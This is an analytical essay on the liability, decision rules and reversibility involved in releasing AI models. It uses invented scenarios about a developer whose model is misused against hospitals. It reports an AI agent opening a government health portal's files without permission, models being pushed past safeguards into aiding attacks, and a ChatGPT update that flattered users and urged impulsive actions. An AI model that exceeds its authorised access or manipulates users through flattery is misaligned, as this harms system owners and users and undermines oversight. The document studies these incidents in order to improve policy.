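The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under it, an injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The Directive counts software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online, and treats a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

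It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract business is therefore not exempt just because the weights are free. A hobbyist who publishes weights is probably exempt, but a firm that builds the hobbyist's model into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If another company substantially modifies Alder's model outside Alder's control and puts it on the market, that company counts as the manufacturer of the new version.

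A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. A defect would be the hardest thing for the families to prove, because a kitchen knife is not defective merely because somebody used it in a murder. The introductory part of the Directive includes some misuse in "reasonably foreseeable use", but its examples are inattentive workers and children, and the Directive refers elsewhere to lawful behaviour. Alder would argue that the term does not cover a criminal attack. The families would answer that the public has a right to expect a general-purpose model to refuse to shut down a hospital. If a court agreed with them, the criminals' part in the deaths would not reduce what Alder owed.

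The Directive also limits who can claim and for what. The patients' heirs could claim for the deaths, but the hospitals could not recover the cost of repairing their computers. Only natural persons can claim, and the rules exclude property and data used for professional purposes. Financial loss alone gives no claim either, so nobody could use the Directive to recover wages lost because a model had changed the labour market.

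### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In European Union law, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Alder could not use the defence if a test it carelessly skipped would have revealed the problem, even though nobody at the company knew about it.

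If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, the defence has to hold for as long as that control lasts. Control includes the ability to supply updates. Suppose Alder opens hosted access to a model in January 2027. In June, researchers publish a new way to get past safeguards like Alder's, and in September criminals use it against a hospital. Nobody could have discovered the weakness in January, but Alder still controlled the model in June, when anyone who read the research could have discovered it. Alder therefore could not defend itself by showing that the weakness was undiscoverable at release.

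Manufacturers have another defence if a defect arose after the product went on sale. They lose it if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one may be liable for the resulting damage.

It is less clear how this applies to published weights. Alder can publish a corrected version, which suggests it keeps some control, but it cannot make anyone install that version. The Directive does not hold manufacturers liable for a missing security update if the owner fails to install the one they supplied. A developer might therefore reduce its legal risk by giving up control, though this could make the public less safe.

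Courts will also have to decide how precisely to describe a defect. Everyone in the industry knows that people can sometimes get models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. The defence will almost never succeed if the defect is this general weakness, but it may succeed often if the defect is one particular trick. The European Union adds that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, which favours the broader description. The table shows how the different rules would apply to the attack.

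| Rule | Careful Alder | Careless Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Does not pay | Pays if the missing test would probably have prevented the deaths |
| Strict liability for unusually dangerous activities | Pays if the court puts the release in that class | Pays on the same condition |
| EU product liability | Pays if the model was defective, unless nobody could have discovered the defect | Pays if the model was defective and the test could have revealed it |

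Claimants get some help with proof. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and presumes a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Developers can rebut these presumptions.

### The position in December 2026

The new rules cover products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. A substantial update counts as a new product, so a hosted model from 2025 could probably come under the new rules later.

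EU countries had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were late. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, and 13 countries, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to the blogger Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People generally cannot rely directly on an EU directive in a claim against a private company, so victims in a late country may have to use the old national law for a while.

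Countries may also remove the development risk defence, either by keeping existing laws that do so or by passing new ones for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. Hungary, for example, has limited the defence for medicines. A separate EU proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to prove in AI cases, but the European Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). A year later, members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

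### Paying for what nobody could foresee

The development risk defence leaves victims to bear losses that nobody could have predicted. One argument for abolishing it is that developers would have more reason to look for harmful behaviour in their models. Rane calls it a paradox that the companies best able to foresee such behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it. If a developer were liable regardless of what it knew, it could not avoid paying by staying ignorant. Suppose a $1 million investigation has a 20 per cent chance of finding and removing a flaw that would otherwise cost the developer $50 million. The investigation avoids $10 million in losses on average, so the developer has a financial reason to carry it out.

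Liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate risks, because claimants can use the results against them. Ramakrishnan expects it to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and finds this especially worrying because society depends on them to find those risks. He concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that governments or independent experts need the power to check developers' work beforehand.

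The other argument for making developers pay is fairness. Alder chose to take the risk and hoped to profit, while the patients had no say. Alder can also insure itself or raise its prices, which spreads the loss over many customers. This argument applies even if Alder could have done nothing differently.

Opponents of liability for unforeseeable harms reply that nobody can take specific precautions against a harm they cannot conceive of. Such liability can only make developers more cautious in general, which may lead them to withhold useful models along with dangerous ones. General caution still helps if it leads a developer to widen access slowly or keep the ability to intervene. But a court would struggle to tell how much caution the rule had produced, or whether it was the right amount.

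Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible damage grows beyond what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is $100 million, or 1 per cent of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers are willing to cover. Weil proposes punitive damages when conduct that caused a smaller harm also risked an uninsurable disaster, so that developers would pay something for that risk while they still could. Courts would then have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened.

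### Monitoring and telling those at risk

Some duties do not depend on having foreseen the harm. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, reports the business ethicist Daryl Koehn's view that unforeseeable results should soften moral judgement but still leave a company with duties to respond. Those duties are to fix the problem quickly, communicate openly, compensate people fairly and make a recurrence less likely. The company also has to monitor for problems, because it can do none of this until it knows something has gone wrong.

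A 2026 incident illustrates the duties to monitor and disclose. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened files without permission on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and had not been publicly released, but the duty to tell those affected is the same. OpenAI told Information Age magazine that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

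Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates from documents that the Australian government released in November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

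ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". A company has some reason to check first, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But Services Australia could have started its own checks in August, and it took only five days to confirm the weakness after receiving the email. During the delay, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same way in. The government was responsible for some of the later delay, since the prime minister's office didn't learn of the problem until nine days after the email reached the agency.

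OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. When only the developer knows about an incident, no one else can respond until it tells them. A sensible first notice would name the affected system, describe what the developer had seen and list what it did not yet know, with corrections to follow.

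A company in OpenAI's position has to volunteer evidence against itself, although nobody has shown that fear of legal claims delayed OpenAI's report. The Australian government was considering whether the agent's actions had broken the law. It was also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. A fixed deadline for reporting would help because the company's lawyers could no longer advise it to wait.

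### Correcting the model and compensating victims

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing those risks and to protect the models against theft. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

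These powers work best on hosted models. If the weights have been published, the developer can still warn users, release a corrected version and help those most likely to be harmed protect themselves. The developer's reporting duty is to regulators, so a hospital at risk may need a direct warning from the developer before officials have reviewed the report.

Compensation is the hardest duty to secure, because the developer may be bankrupt or have a valid defence. The European Union's Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. The German parliament has asked its government to consider a privately funded scheme and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. The request is not binding, according to A&O Shearman.

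Claims also expire. Under the Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and loses the right to compensation ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this longer period for the modified product. If someone uses an unmodified copy of Alder's weights to attack a hospital thirty years after publication, the victims will have no claim under these rules, even if they can prove that the model was defective from the start.

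## Robustness across possible futures

A developer deciding whether to withhold a model, offer staged hosted access or release open weights often has no defensible probabilities for the possible outcomes. One response is to look for a robust option, which performs acceptably across many possible futures rather than best in the one considered most likely. This idea can be turned into a rule in several ways, and they lead to different choices about the release.

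### One table, three rules

Suppose the developer considers three scenarios. In the first, defenders gain most from such models, because hospitals quickly find and repair flaws in their own systems. In the second, attackers gain most. In the third, a rival releases a similar model whatever the developer does. The table shows the total good or harm from each option in each scenario. The figures here and in the rest of the section are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real values.

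| Option | Defenders gain most | Attackers gain most | A rival releases anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Staged hosted access | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| Open weights | 70 | −100 | 25 |

To maximise expected value, the developer needs a probability for each scenario. If these are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected value of open weights is:

0.8 × 70 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 25 = 48.5

Hosted access comes to 32 and withholding to −1, so the developer publishes the weights.

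The maximin rule uses no probabilities. The developer finds the worst result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Withholding the model has a worst result of −10, compared with −20 and −100 for the other two options, so the developer withholds it.

An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between its value and the value of the best option in that scenario. Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest.

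| Option | Defenders gain most | Attackers gain most | A rival releases anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 70 | 0 | 35 | 70 |
| Staged hosted access | 30 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Open weights | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

This rule picks hosted access. Analysts often use the rule for environmental policy. For example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 versions of a model and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

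Maximin compares options only by their worst cases. Here, using it means giving up a gain of 40 in the first scenario to avoid a worst case that is only 10 points lower. Some writers nevertheless base the precautionary principle on it. Minimax regret also counts missed benefits, but a single scenario can still decide the result.

Expected value takes every scenario into account, but which option comes out best can depend heavily on a guessed probability. If the rival's scenario keeps its probability of 0.1, open weights has the highest expected value as long as the probability that attackers gain most is below 0.25. Hosted access is best between 0.25 and 0.65, and withholding is best above 0.65. Suppose the developer guesses 0.1, but its evidence fits 0.4 equally well. At 0.4, open weights has an expected value of −2.5, while hosted access has one of 14. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers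 Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) take the main worry behind robust methods to be that the best option on a person's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

### Robust decision making

The real uncertainties combine in far more ways than three scenarios can cover. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making around 2000 to explore such combinations by computer. Lempert and three colleagues set out the method in 2006 in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*. Analysts propose a strategy, look for groups of futures in which it does badly, and work out the trade-offs of guarding against them.

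RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* divides the work into four steps, which a developer could apply to a release as follows:

1. *Structure the decision.* The developer meets hospital staff, security researchers and others. Together they list the options, the goals, the uncertainties and how these affect each other.
2. *Generate cases.* A computer model runs each option through thousands of combinations. In some, attackers need two weeks to find a substitute for the model, and in others two years. Hospitals might need a day or a year to repair a flaw.
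3. *Find where each option fails.* Statistical software searches the results for what the failures have in common. Hosted access might fail mainly when a rival publishes weights within three months and hospitals take more than six to make repairs.
4. *Weigh the trade-offs and revise.* The participants decide whether protection against those failures is worth its cost. They might add an option that gives hospitals access two months before anyone else, and then run the analysis again.

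In traditional scenario planning, people write two or three stories about the future before they examine their options, whereas in robust decision making they identify the scenarios that matter through analysis. They may also revise their options during the analysis. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of planners who study how flood walls would perform in many possible futures and discover wall layouts they had not considered.

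Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application by Robalino and Lempert (2000), who asked when governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. They simulated a varied population of energy users whose decisions affected the economy and, in turn, one another. They used a computer to select 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a much larger number, and for each combination they calculated the regret of a tax, a subsidy and a mixture of the two.

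The mixture could do better than the tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technology became more productive as its use grew or people learned about it by adopting it. The method's last step is to search the full range of assumptions for counterexamples to the recommendation.

Robust decision making reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, which people then have to judge. Lempert and his colleagues say that it doesn't determine the best strategy. Nobody knows whether it leads to better long-run results, because it is too recent for those results to have arrived. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. There is plenty of evidence that conventional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but this doesn't show that robust decision making works.

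### A scenario nobody had listed

Suppose that after the developer has chosen hosted access, an outside adviser suggests a fourth scenario, in which hospitals, banks and governments come to rely on a model that only the developer can change, giving the developer a dangerous amount of power. In this scenario withholding is worth 0, hosted access −80 and open weights 30. The largest regret of hosted access rises from 30 to 110, and withholding is now the minimax regret choice.

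A second adviser then suggests a fifth scenario, in which intruders steal the withheld model and hospitals have no comparable model for defence. In this scenario, withholding is worth −120, hosted access −30 and open weights 0.

| Option | Largest regret, three scenarios | With the fourth | With the fifth as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 70 | 70 | 120 |
| Staged hosted access | 30 | 110 | 110 |
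| Open weights | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The rule picks | Hosted access | Withholding | Open weights |

The developer's arithmetic was correct and the original figures did not change, but each option was robust only relative to a particular list of scenarios. A developer cannot know how its choice would perform in scenarios it is unaware of. Maximin has the same weakness, since it still selects withholding after the fourth scenario is added but switches to hosted access after the fifth.

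A new scenario changes expected value less if the developer thinks it unlikely. If the fourth scenario is given a probability of 0.05, taken from the first, open weights still lead hosted access by 46.5 to 26. Under minimax regret, a listed scenario has its full effect however improbable it is. This protects the developer from underestimating a danger it has thought of, but it also gives whoever writes the list a great deal of influence.

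Perhaps options that do well in all the known scenarios are also more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but are unsure whether to endorse it. The example gives some reason to doubt it, since hosted access was the most robust option by minimax regret and then did worst in the fourth scenario. It did worst because the developer kept control of the model, which had also limited the damage from attackers.

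Users of the method can at least make their lists more complete. A computer can search for combinations that would make a plan fail, and people with different backgrounds can suggest dangers the model leaves out. The search cannot find a concentration of power if nobody has included power in the model, so the developer needs outsiders at the first step and again after each round.

### Good enough in most futures

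*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes a rule called robust satisficing. To satisfice is to accept a satisfactory result instead of searching for the best one. Under this rule, decision-makers first set what result would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should count the cases in which an option is good enough rather than those in which it is best. They compare the two methods to voting. Suppose the developer's evidence allows any probability from 0.05 to 0.55 that attackers gain most, with the probability of the rival's scenario still at 0.1. Each probability in the range counts as one voter. If every voter supports only the option with the highest expected value, hosted access wins with 60 per cent of the vote and open weights gets 40 per cent.

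Now the developer realises that it could widen hosted access in monthly or quarterly steps. The two versions are almost the same, and each is slightly better than the other on half of the range that hosted access had won. Each gets 30 per cent, so open weights wins with 40 per cent, although nothing about it has improved. In elections, this problem is called vote-splitting.

Under approval voting, each voter supports every option that is good enough. If "good enough" means an expected value of at least 8, hosted access is approved across 90 per cent of the range, open weights across about 58 per cent, and withholding across none of it. The monthly and quarterly versions of hosted access would each get about 90 per cent, so splitting it would not make open weights win. This matters because any policy can be split into almost any number of versions.

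This defence works only if "good enough" means a fixed level. Many users of robust decision making instead call an option satisfactory if its regret is small, and regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the developer adds an option to the original three-scenario table: lending the model exclusively to a government agency that hunts intruders. This is worth −20 if defenders gain most, 60 if attackers do, and 0 if a rival releases anyway. Its largest regret is 90, so the developer rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret of hosted access from 30 to 80, while withholding's stays at 70. The minimax regret choice therefore changes from hosted access to withholding because of an option the developer doesn't want.

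Lempert and colleagues defend regret on the ground that decision-makers don't want their choice to look foolish in hindsight next to the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern much less weight than the problem of irrelevant options. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If the earth became too hot for life and no available policy could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

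A fixed level also has a drawback, because the result depends on which level the developer chooses. If the developer requires an expected value of 40, it will favor open weights, since hosted access never reaches that level. If it accepts anything above −5, hosted access and withholding both qualify across the whole range, and it needs another way to choose between them. A developer that sets the level after seeing the results can often get the answer it wants. It should therefore state beforehand what harm it would consider unacceptable, preferably after asking the people who would suffer it.

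Mogensen and Thorstad also admit that their argument shows only that approval voting is better than one rival method. Another voting method that needs no fixed level might be better still.

### Probabilities hidden in the choice of scenarios

Critics object that robust methods are meant to do without probabilities but bring them in through the choice of scenarios. In the original three scenarios, if a result of at least 0 counts as good enough, each of the three options passes in two. If the developer lists attacks on hospitals and attacks on power stations as separate scenarios, with the same values, withholding passes in three and the others in two. If it instead lists an American and a Chinese rival separately, withholding passes in two and the others in three. Dividing a scenario in two gives it more weight, much as raising its probability would.

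*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* also considers averaging the regrets, which has the same effect. Averaging ranks the options exactly as expected value would if every scenario were equally likely. Across the first three scenarios, hosted access has the lowest average regret. When the fourth is added, open weights have the lowest average regret, whereas withholding has the lowest maximum regret.

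Listing a scenario twice doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, but leaving one out can. The developer has not included a scenario in which its model starts a nuclear war. If it left this out because it seemed too far-fetched, it has made a rough judgement of probability.

The objection also applies to ranges of probabilities. The claim that hosted access is good enough on 90 per cent of the range depends on how the range is measured. If the measure reflects how likely each probability is to be the right one, the developer can average them into a single probability and could simply compare expected values there. For an evenly weighted range from 0.05 to 0.55, the average is 0.30, at which hosted access is worth 20 and open weights 14.5.

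Mogensen and Thorstad offer a tentative reply. The averaging makes sense only if exactly one probability in the range is correct and the developer doesn't know which. But many philosophers who accept imprecise probabilities think that when the evidence is ambiguous, the whole range is the right response to it. On this view, measuring how much of the range supports an option is like counting a committee's votes, which doesn't require estimating how likely each member is to be right.

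They concede that this reply doesn't suit everyone who uses the methods, since many speak of "unknown" probabilities, which suggests that correct ones exist. They also find the objection harder to answer when the analysis uses scenarios instead of probabilities, because exactly one complete description of the future will come true. Analysts usually apply robust decision making with scenarios, as the developer did with its table, so the critics seem to be right about these cases.

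The method can still be useful if its users admit this. The developer's advisers may never agree on whether the probability that attackers gain most is 0.05 or 0.2, but they don't need to, because releasing open weights is the best option at both. If one of them thinks the probability is 0.4, they know that their disagreement matters and what evidence might settle it. Robalino and Lempert used probabilities similarly to show which beliefs about climate damage and the economy would favour each policy.

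### Applications to AI

Researchers have recommended these methods for AI policy more often than they have used them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. It suggests testing rules on simulated populations before governments adopt them, mainly to find side effects and see how people would adapt. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators under deep uncertainty need the capacity to act early and expand their response, rules that respond quickly to change, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems.

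*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers recommend using such forecasts to construct scenarios, and preparing for those that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans. They also recommend deciding in advance which events should prompt a review of a plan, such as the arrival of an AI system that can complete several-week software projects without help. They didn't test particular policies across simulated futures.

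A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, proposes software that would generate tens of thousands of futures for organisations working on AI policy. The author knew of nobody doing this at the time. The post compares the approach to preparing for a board game by testing a general strategy on a huge number of games, finding out where it loses, and watching for those positions. It compares ordinary scenario planning to predicting the opponent's most likely moves, which it considers worse preparation because one surprise makes it useless. The author also warns that organisations sharing one model might all miss the same thing.

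The closest example involving AI model releases is Commey's comparison of four release policies. Its results depended on the ranges of values Commey allowed, as critics of hidden probabilities would expect.

Computer models of planning problems may become easier to build. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn people's descriptions of such problems into working models. They tried this on lake pollution and electricity market bidding, and got acceptable models after a few rounds of human correction. A developer could try the same with a release, but would still have to find out how fast hospitals make repairs, because a language model cannot supply measurements that nobody has taken.

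### Strengthening society whatever is released

Some measures help in many scenarios, whichever option the developer chooses. A hospital with tested backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attackers used this developer's model, a rival's or none. This ability to absorb a shock and keep working is usually called resilience.

Suppose a programme to help hospitals repair security flaws costs 5 in every scenario and prevents harm worth 20 wherever attackers obtain a capable model. Paying for the programme limits the developer's regret to 5, which occurs if attackers never obtain such a model, while not paying risks a regret of 15 if they do. Both figures hold even if the developer withholds its own model, because a rival may release one.

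Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and don't adequately cover what happens when prevention fails. Even if a safeguard stops 99 per cent of serious attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Mengesha still thinks prevention matters most where human survival is at stake, but expects extra effort to achieve more if it goes into preparing a response.

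Resilience is neglected partly because the developer pays for it while everyone benefits, including its rivals. Uncertainty makes this problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, or what would happen if they fell short, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

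Other fields have arrangements that AI developers could copy. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, in which developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans before a crisis. Each plan would state what event would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. An organisation could lose a financial bond if it failed to act as promised. In the running example, a hospital network might learn from the registry that its plan relied on the developer to shut down an account within an hour, while the developer's plan allowed a day.

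The registry is only a proposal, and it too depends on somebody thinking of the scenarios. Even so, organisations that have practised working together on one emergency may cope better with another that was not on the list. Resilience also has limits as a robust policy. Repairing hospital software does nothing about a developer that has become too powerful. A developer might also treat stronger hospitals as a reason to publish a more dangerous model, which could undo the safety gained from the repairs.

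## Reversibility and the value of waiting

So far we have assumed that the developer chooses once, on release day, between withholding its model, hosting it and publishing the weights. It could also host the model for a year and decide about the weights afterwards, when it knows more. It can't publish the weights first and withdraw them later, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Hosting first therefore has value because it keeps both options open, and comparing the expected results of each choice on release day leaves that value out. Economists worked out how to calculate this value in the 1970s.

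### Hosting for a year first

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that could be either preserved or developed, when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth untouched. A government can preserve the land now and still allow building in ten years, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. If people will learn more about the land's worth in the meantime, preservation has extra value, which the paper calls quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the delay brings information.

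Suppose publishing the weights has a 60 per cent chance of turning out well, for a gain of 100, and a 40 per cent chance of turning out badly, for a loss of 100. (These figures are invented too.) Publishing now is worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

A year of hosted access brings a gain of 5. But other models improve during the year, so the good outcome is worth only 90 after the delay. When the year is over, the developer either publishes the weights or withdraws the model, and withdrawal is worth 0. If the developer has found out which case holds, it publishes only in the good one, and waiting is worth:

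5 + 0.6 × 90 = 59

If it has learned nothing, it still does better to publish than to withdraw, and waiting is worth:

5 + 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100 = 19

| Choice | Result in the good case | Result in the bad case | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| Host for a year, learn nothing, publish | 95 | −95 | 19 |
| Host for a year, learn which case holds, then decide | 95 | 5 | 59 |

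The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, 59 − 19 = 40. All of it comes from the 40 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 100. The calculation uses only averages, so the quasi-option value matters even to a developer who doesn't dislike risk.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision. If this developer had no chance to learn, it would publish at once, which is worth 20, rather than wait, which is worth 19. The information therefore improves its result by 39, while the quasi-option value is 40.

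The developer may have no good reason to settle on 60 per cent as the probability of the good case. If the probability could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent, publishing now is worth between −20 and +40, so the developer can't tell whether it would do more good than harm. Waiting and learning is worth between 41 and 68, and is the better choice unless the probability is above about 95 per cent. Advisers who disagree about the odds can therefore still agree to wait, but they need grounds for thinking that they will learn during the year which case they are in.

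### What the year has to reveal

A real trial would rarely be so conclusive. Suppose that if publication would turn out badly, a sign of this appears during the year with probability d, and that the sign never appears if publication would turn out well. Waiting is then worth 19 + 40d, compared with 20 for publishing now, so waiting is better if d is more than 2.5 per cent. Delay loses little value in this example, so even a poor trial justifies it.

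False alarms make a trial less useful. If the sign also appears in the good case, with probability f, a developer that withdraws the model whenever it sees the sign can expect 19 + 40d − 54f. When the sign appears in half of bad cases and a fifth of good ones, waiting is worth about 28. If it appeared in only a quarter of bad cases, with the same rate of false alarms, the developer would do slightly better to ignore it.

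The value of d depends mainly on how soon the effects appear. Attempts to use a hosted model to break into hospital computers would show up in its logs within months. But programmers might take thirty years to lose the ability to check code themselves, and the first year would show hardly any sign of it. If that is the danger, d is close to zero, and waiting is worth 19 compared with 20 for publishing now. Being able to reverse a decision therefore helps little against effects that appear only after decades. A thirty-year trial would not solve the problem, since programmers can come to depend on a hosted model as easily as on a published one.

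Waiting can still be worthwhile if it averts harm. If hospitals use the year to repair their systems, and the bad outcome then does 80 units of harm instead of 100, waiting is worth 5 + 54 − 32 = 27 even if the developer learns nothing. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) rely partly on this kind of improvement in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, where they argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish "at least initially" but may become safe to publish as society grows more resilient and safety methods improve.

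The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out that the original 1974 argument rested on the assumption that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about AI models does arrive this way, for instance from outside research or other developers' releases. But a hosted trial can't directly show what strangers will do once they can modify the weights. If publishing the weights were the only way to find out, waiting would be worth 19 again. A developer that published to find out would learn the answer too late for this model, but could use it for the next one.

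The developer could publish a smaller model from the same family and watch what people do with it. This resembles developing part of the land. Hanemann found that some of the standard conclusions have to change when partial development is an option. The smaller model's weights could not be recalled either, but releasing them would put less at stake.

### Stopping access and undoing effects

Withdrawing a model stops further use but doesn't undo the effects of earlier use. An intruder who had already used it to list the weak points of a hundred hospitals would still have the list. The worked case leaves this out by giving withdrawal a value of 0, as if the developer could put the world back as it was.

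| What a release leaves behind | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|
| Hosted access | End it, often within a day |
| Copies of the weights | Publish a correction, which people may ignore |
| Code, advice and lists of flaws that users have saved | Warn those at risk |
| The knowledge that such a model is possible | Nothing |
| Rivals' imitations | Very little |
| Users' dependence | Give notice, offer a substitute and help people move |

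Open weights are the hardest to deal with because, as Seger and colleagues put it, there is no "undo" function if serious harm appears. They add that a malicious user who relies on a flaw in the model has a reason not to install the fix. But most of the other rows apply to hosted models too. When a developer shows that its model can find flaws no other model could, rivals learn that this is possible and can keep working towards it after the developer closes the service.

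### An update that lasted five days

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model that was then the default in the chatbot ChatGPT, and later reversed the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, partly because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

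The rollback restored the earlier version for ChatGPT's users, but it could not undo what the model had encouraged people to do in the meantime. Someone who had quit a job on its advice would still be out of work. OpenAI also wrote that it now fully recognised how people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before. This use had grown after the model was released. If the company had published the update's weights, people who enjoyed the flattery could still be running that version.

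### Removing a model that people depend on

OpenAI found it much harder to remove GPT-4o altogether. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and took the older model out of ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025). After a day of protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again by default, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users did not get it back.

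*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts in the first nine days of the protest against GPT-4o's removal. About 13 per cent described dependence on the model for work, and about 27 per cent described attachment to it as a companion. One user who ran a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. These people may not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, and Lai warns that people who post in public may exaggerate their grief or anger for effect.

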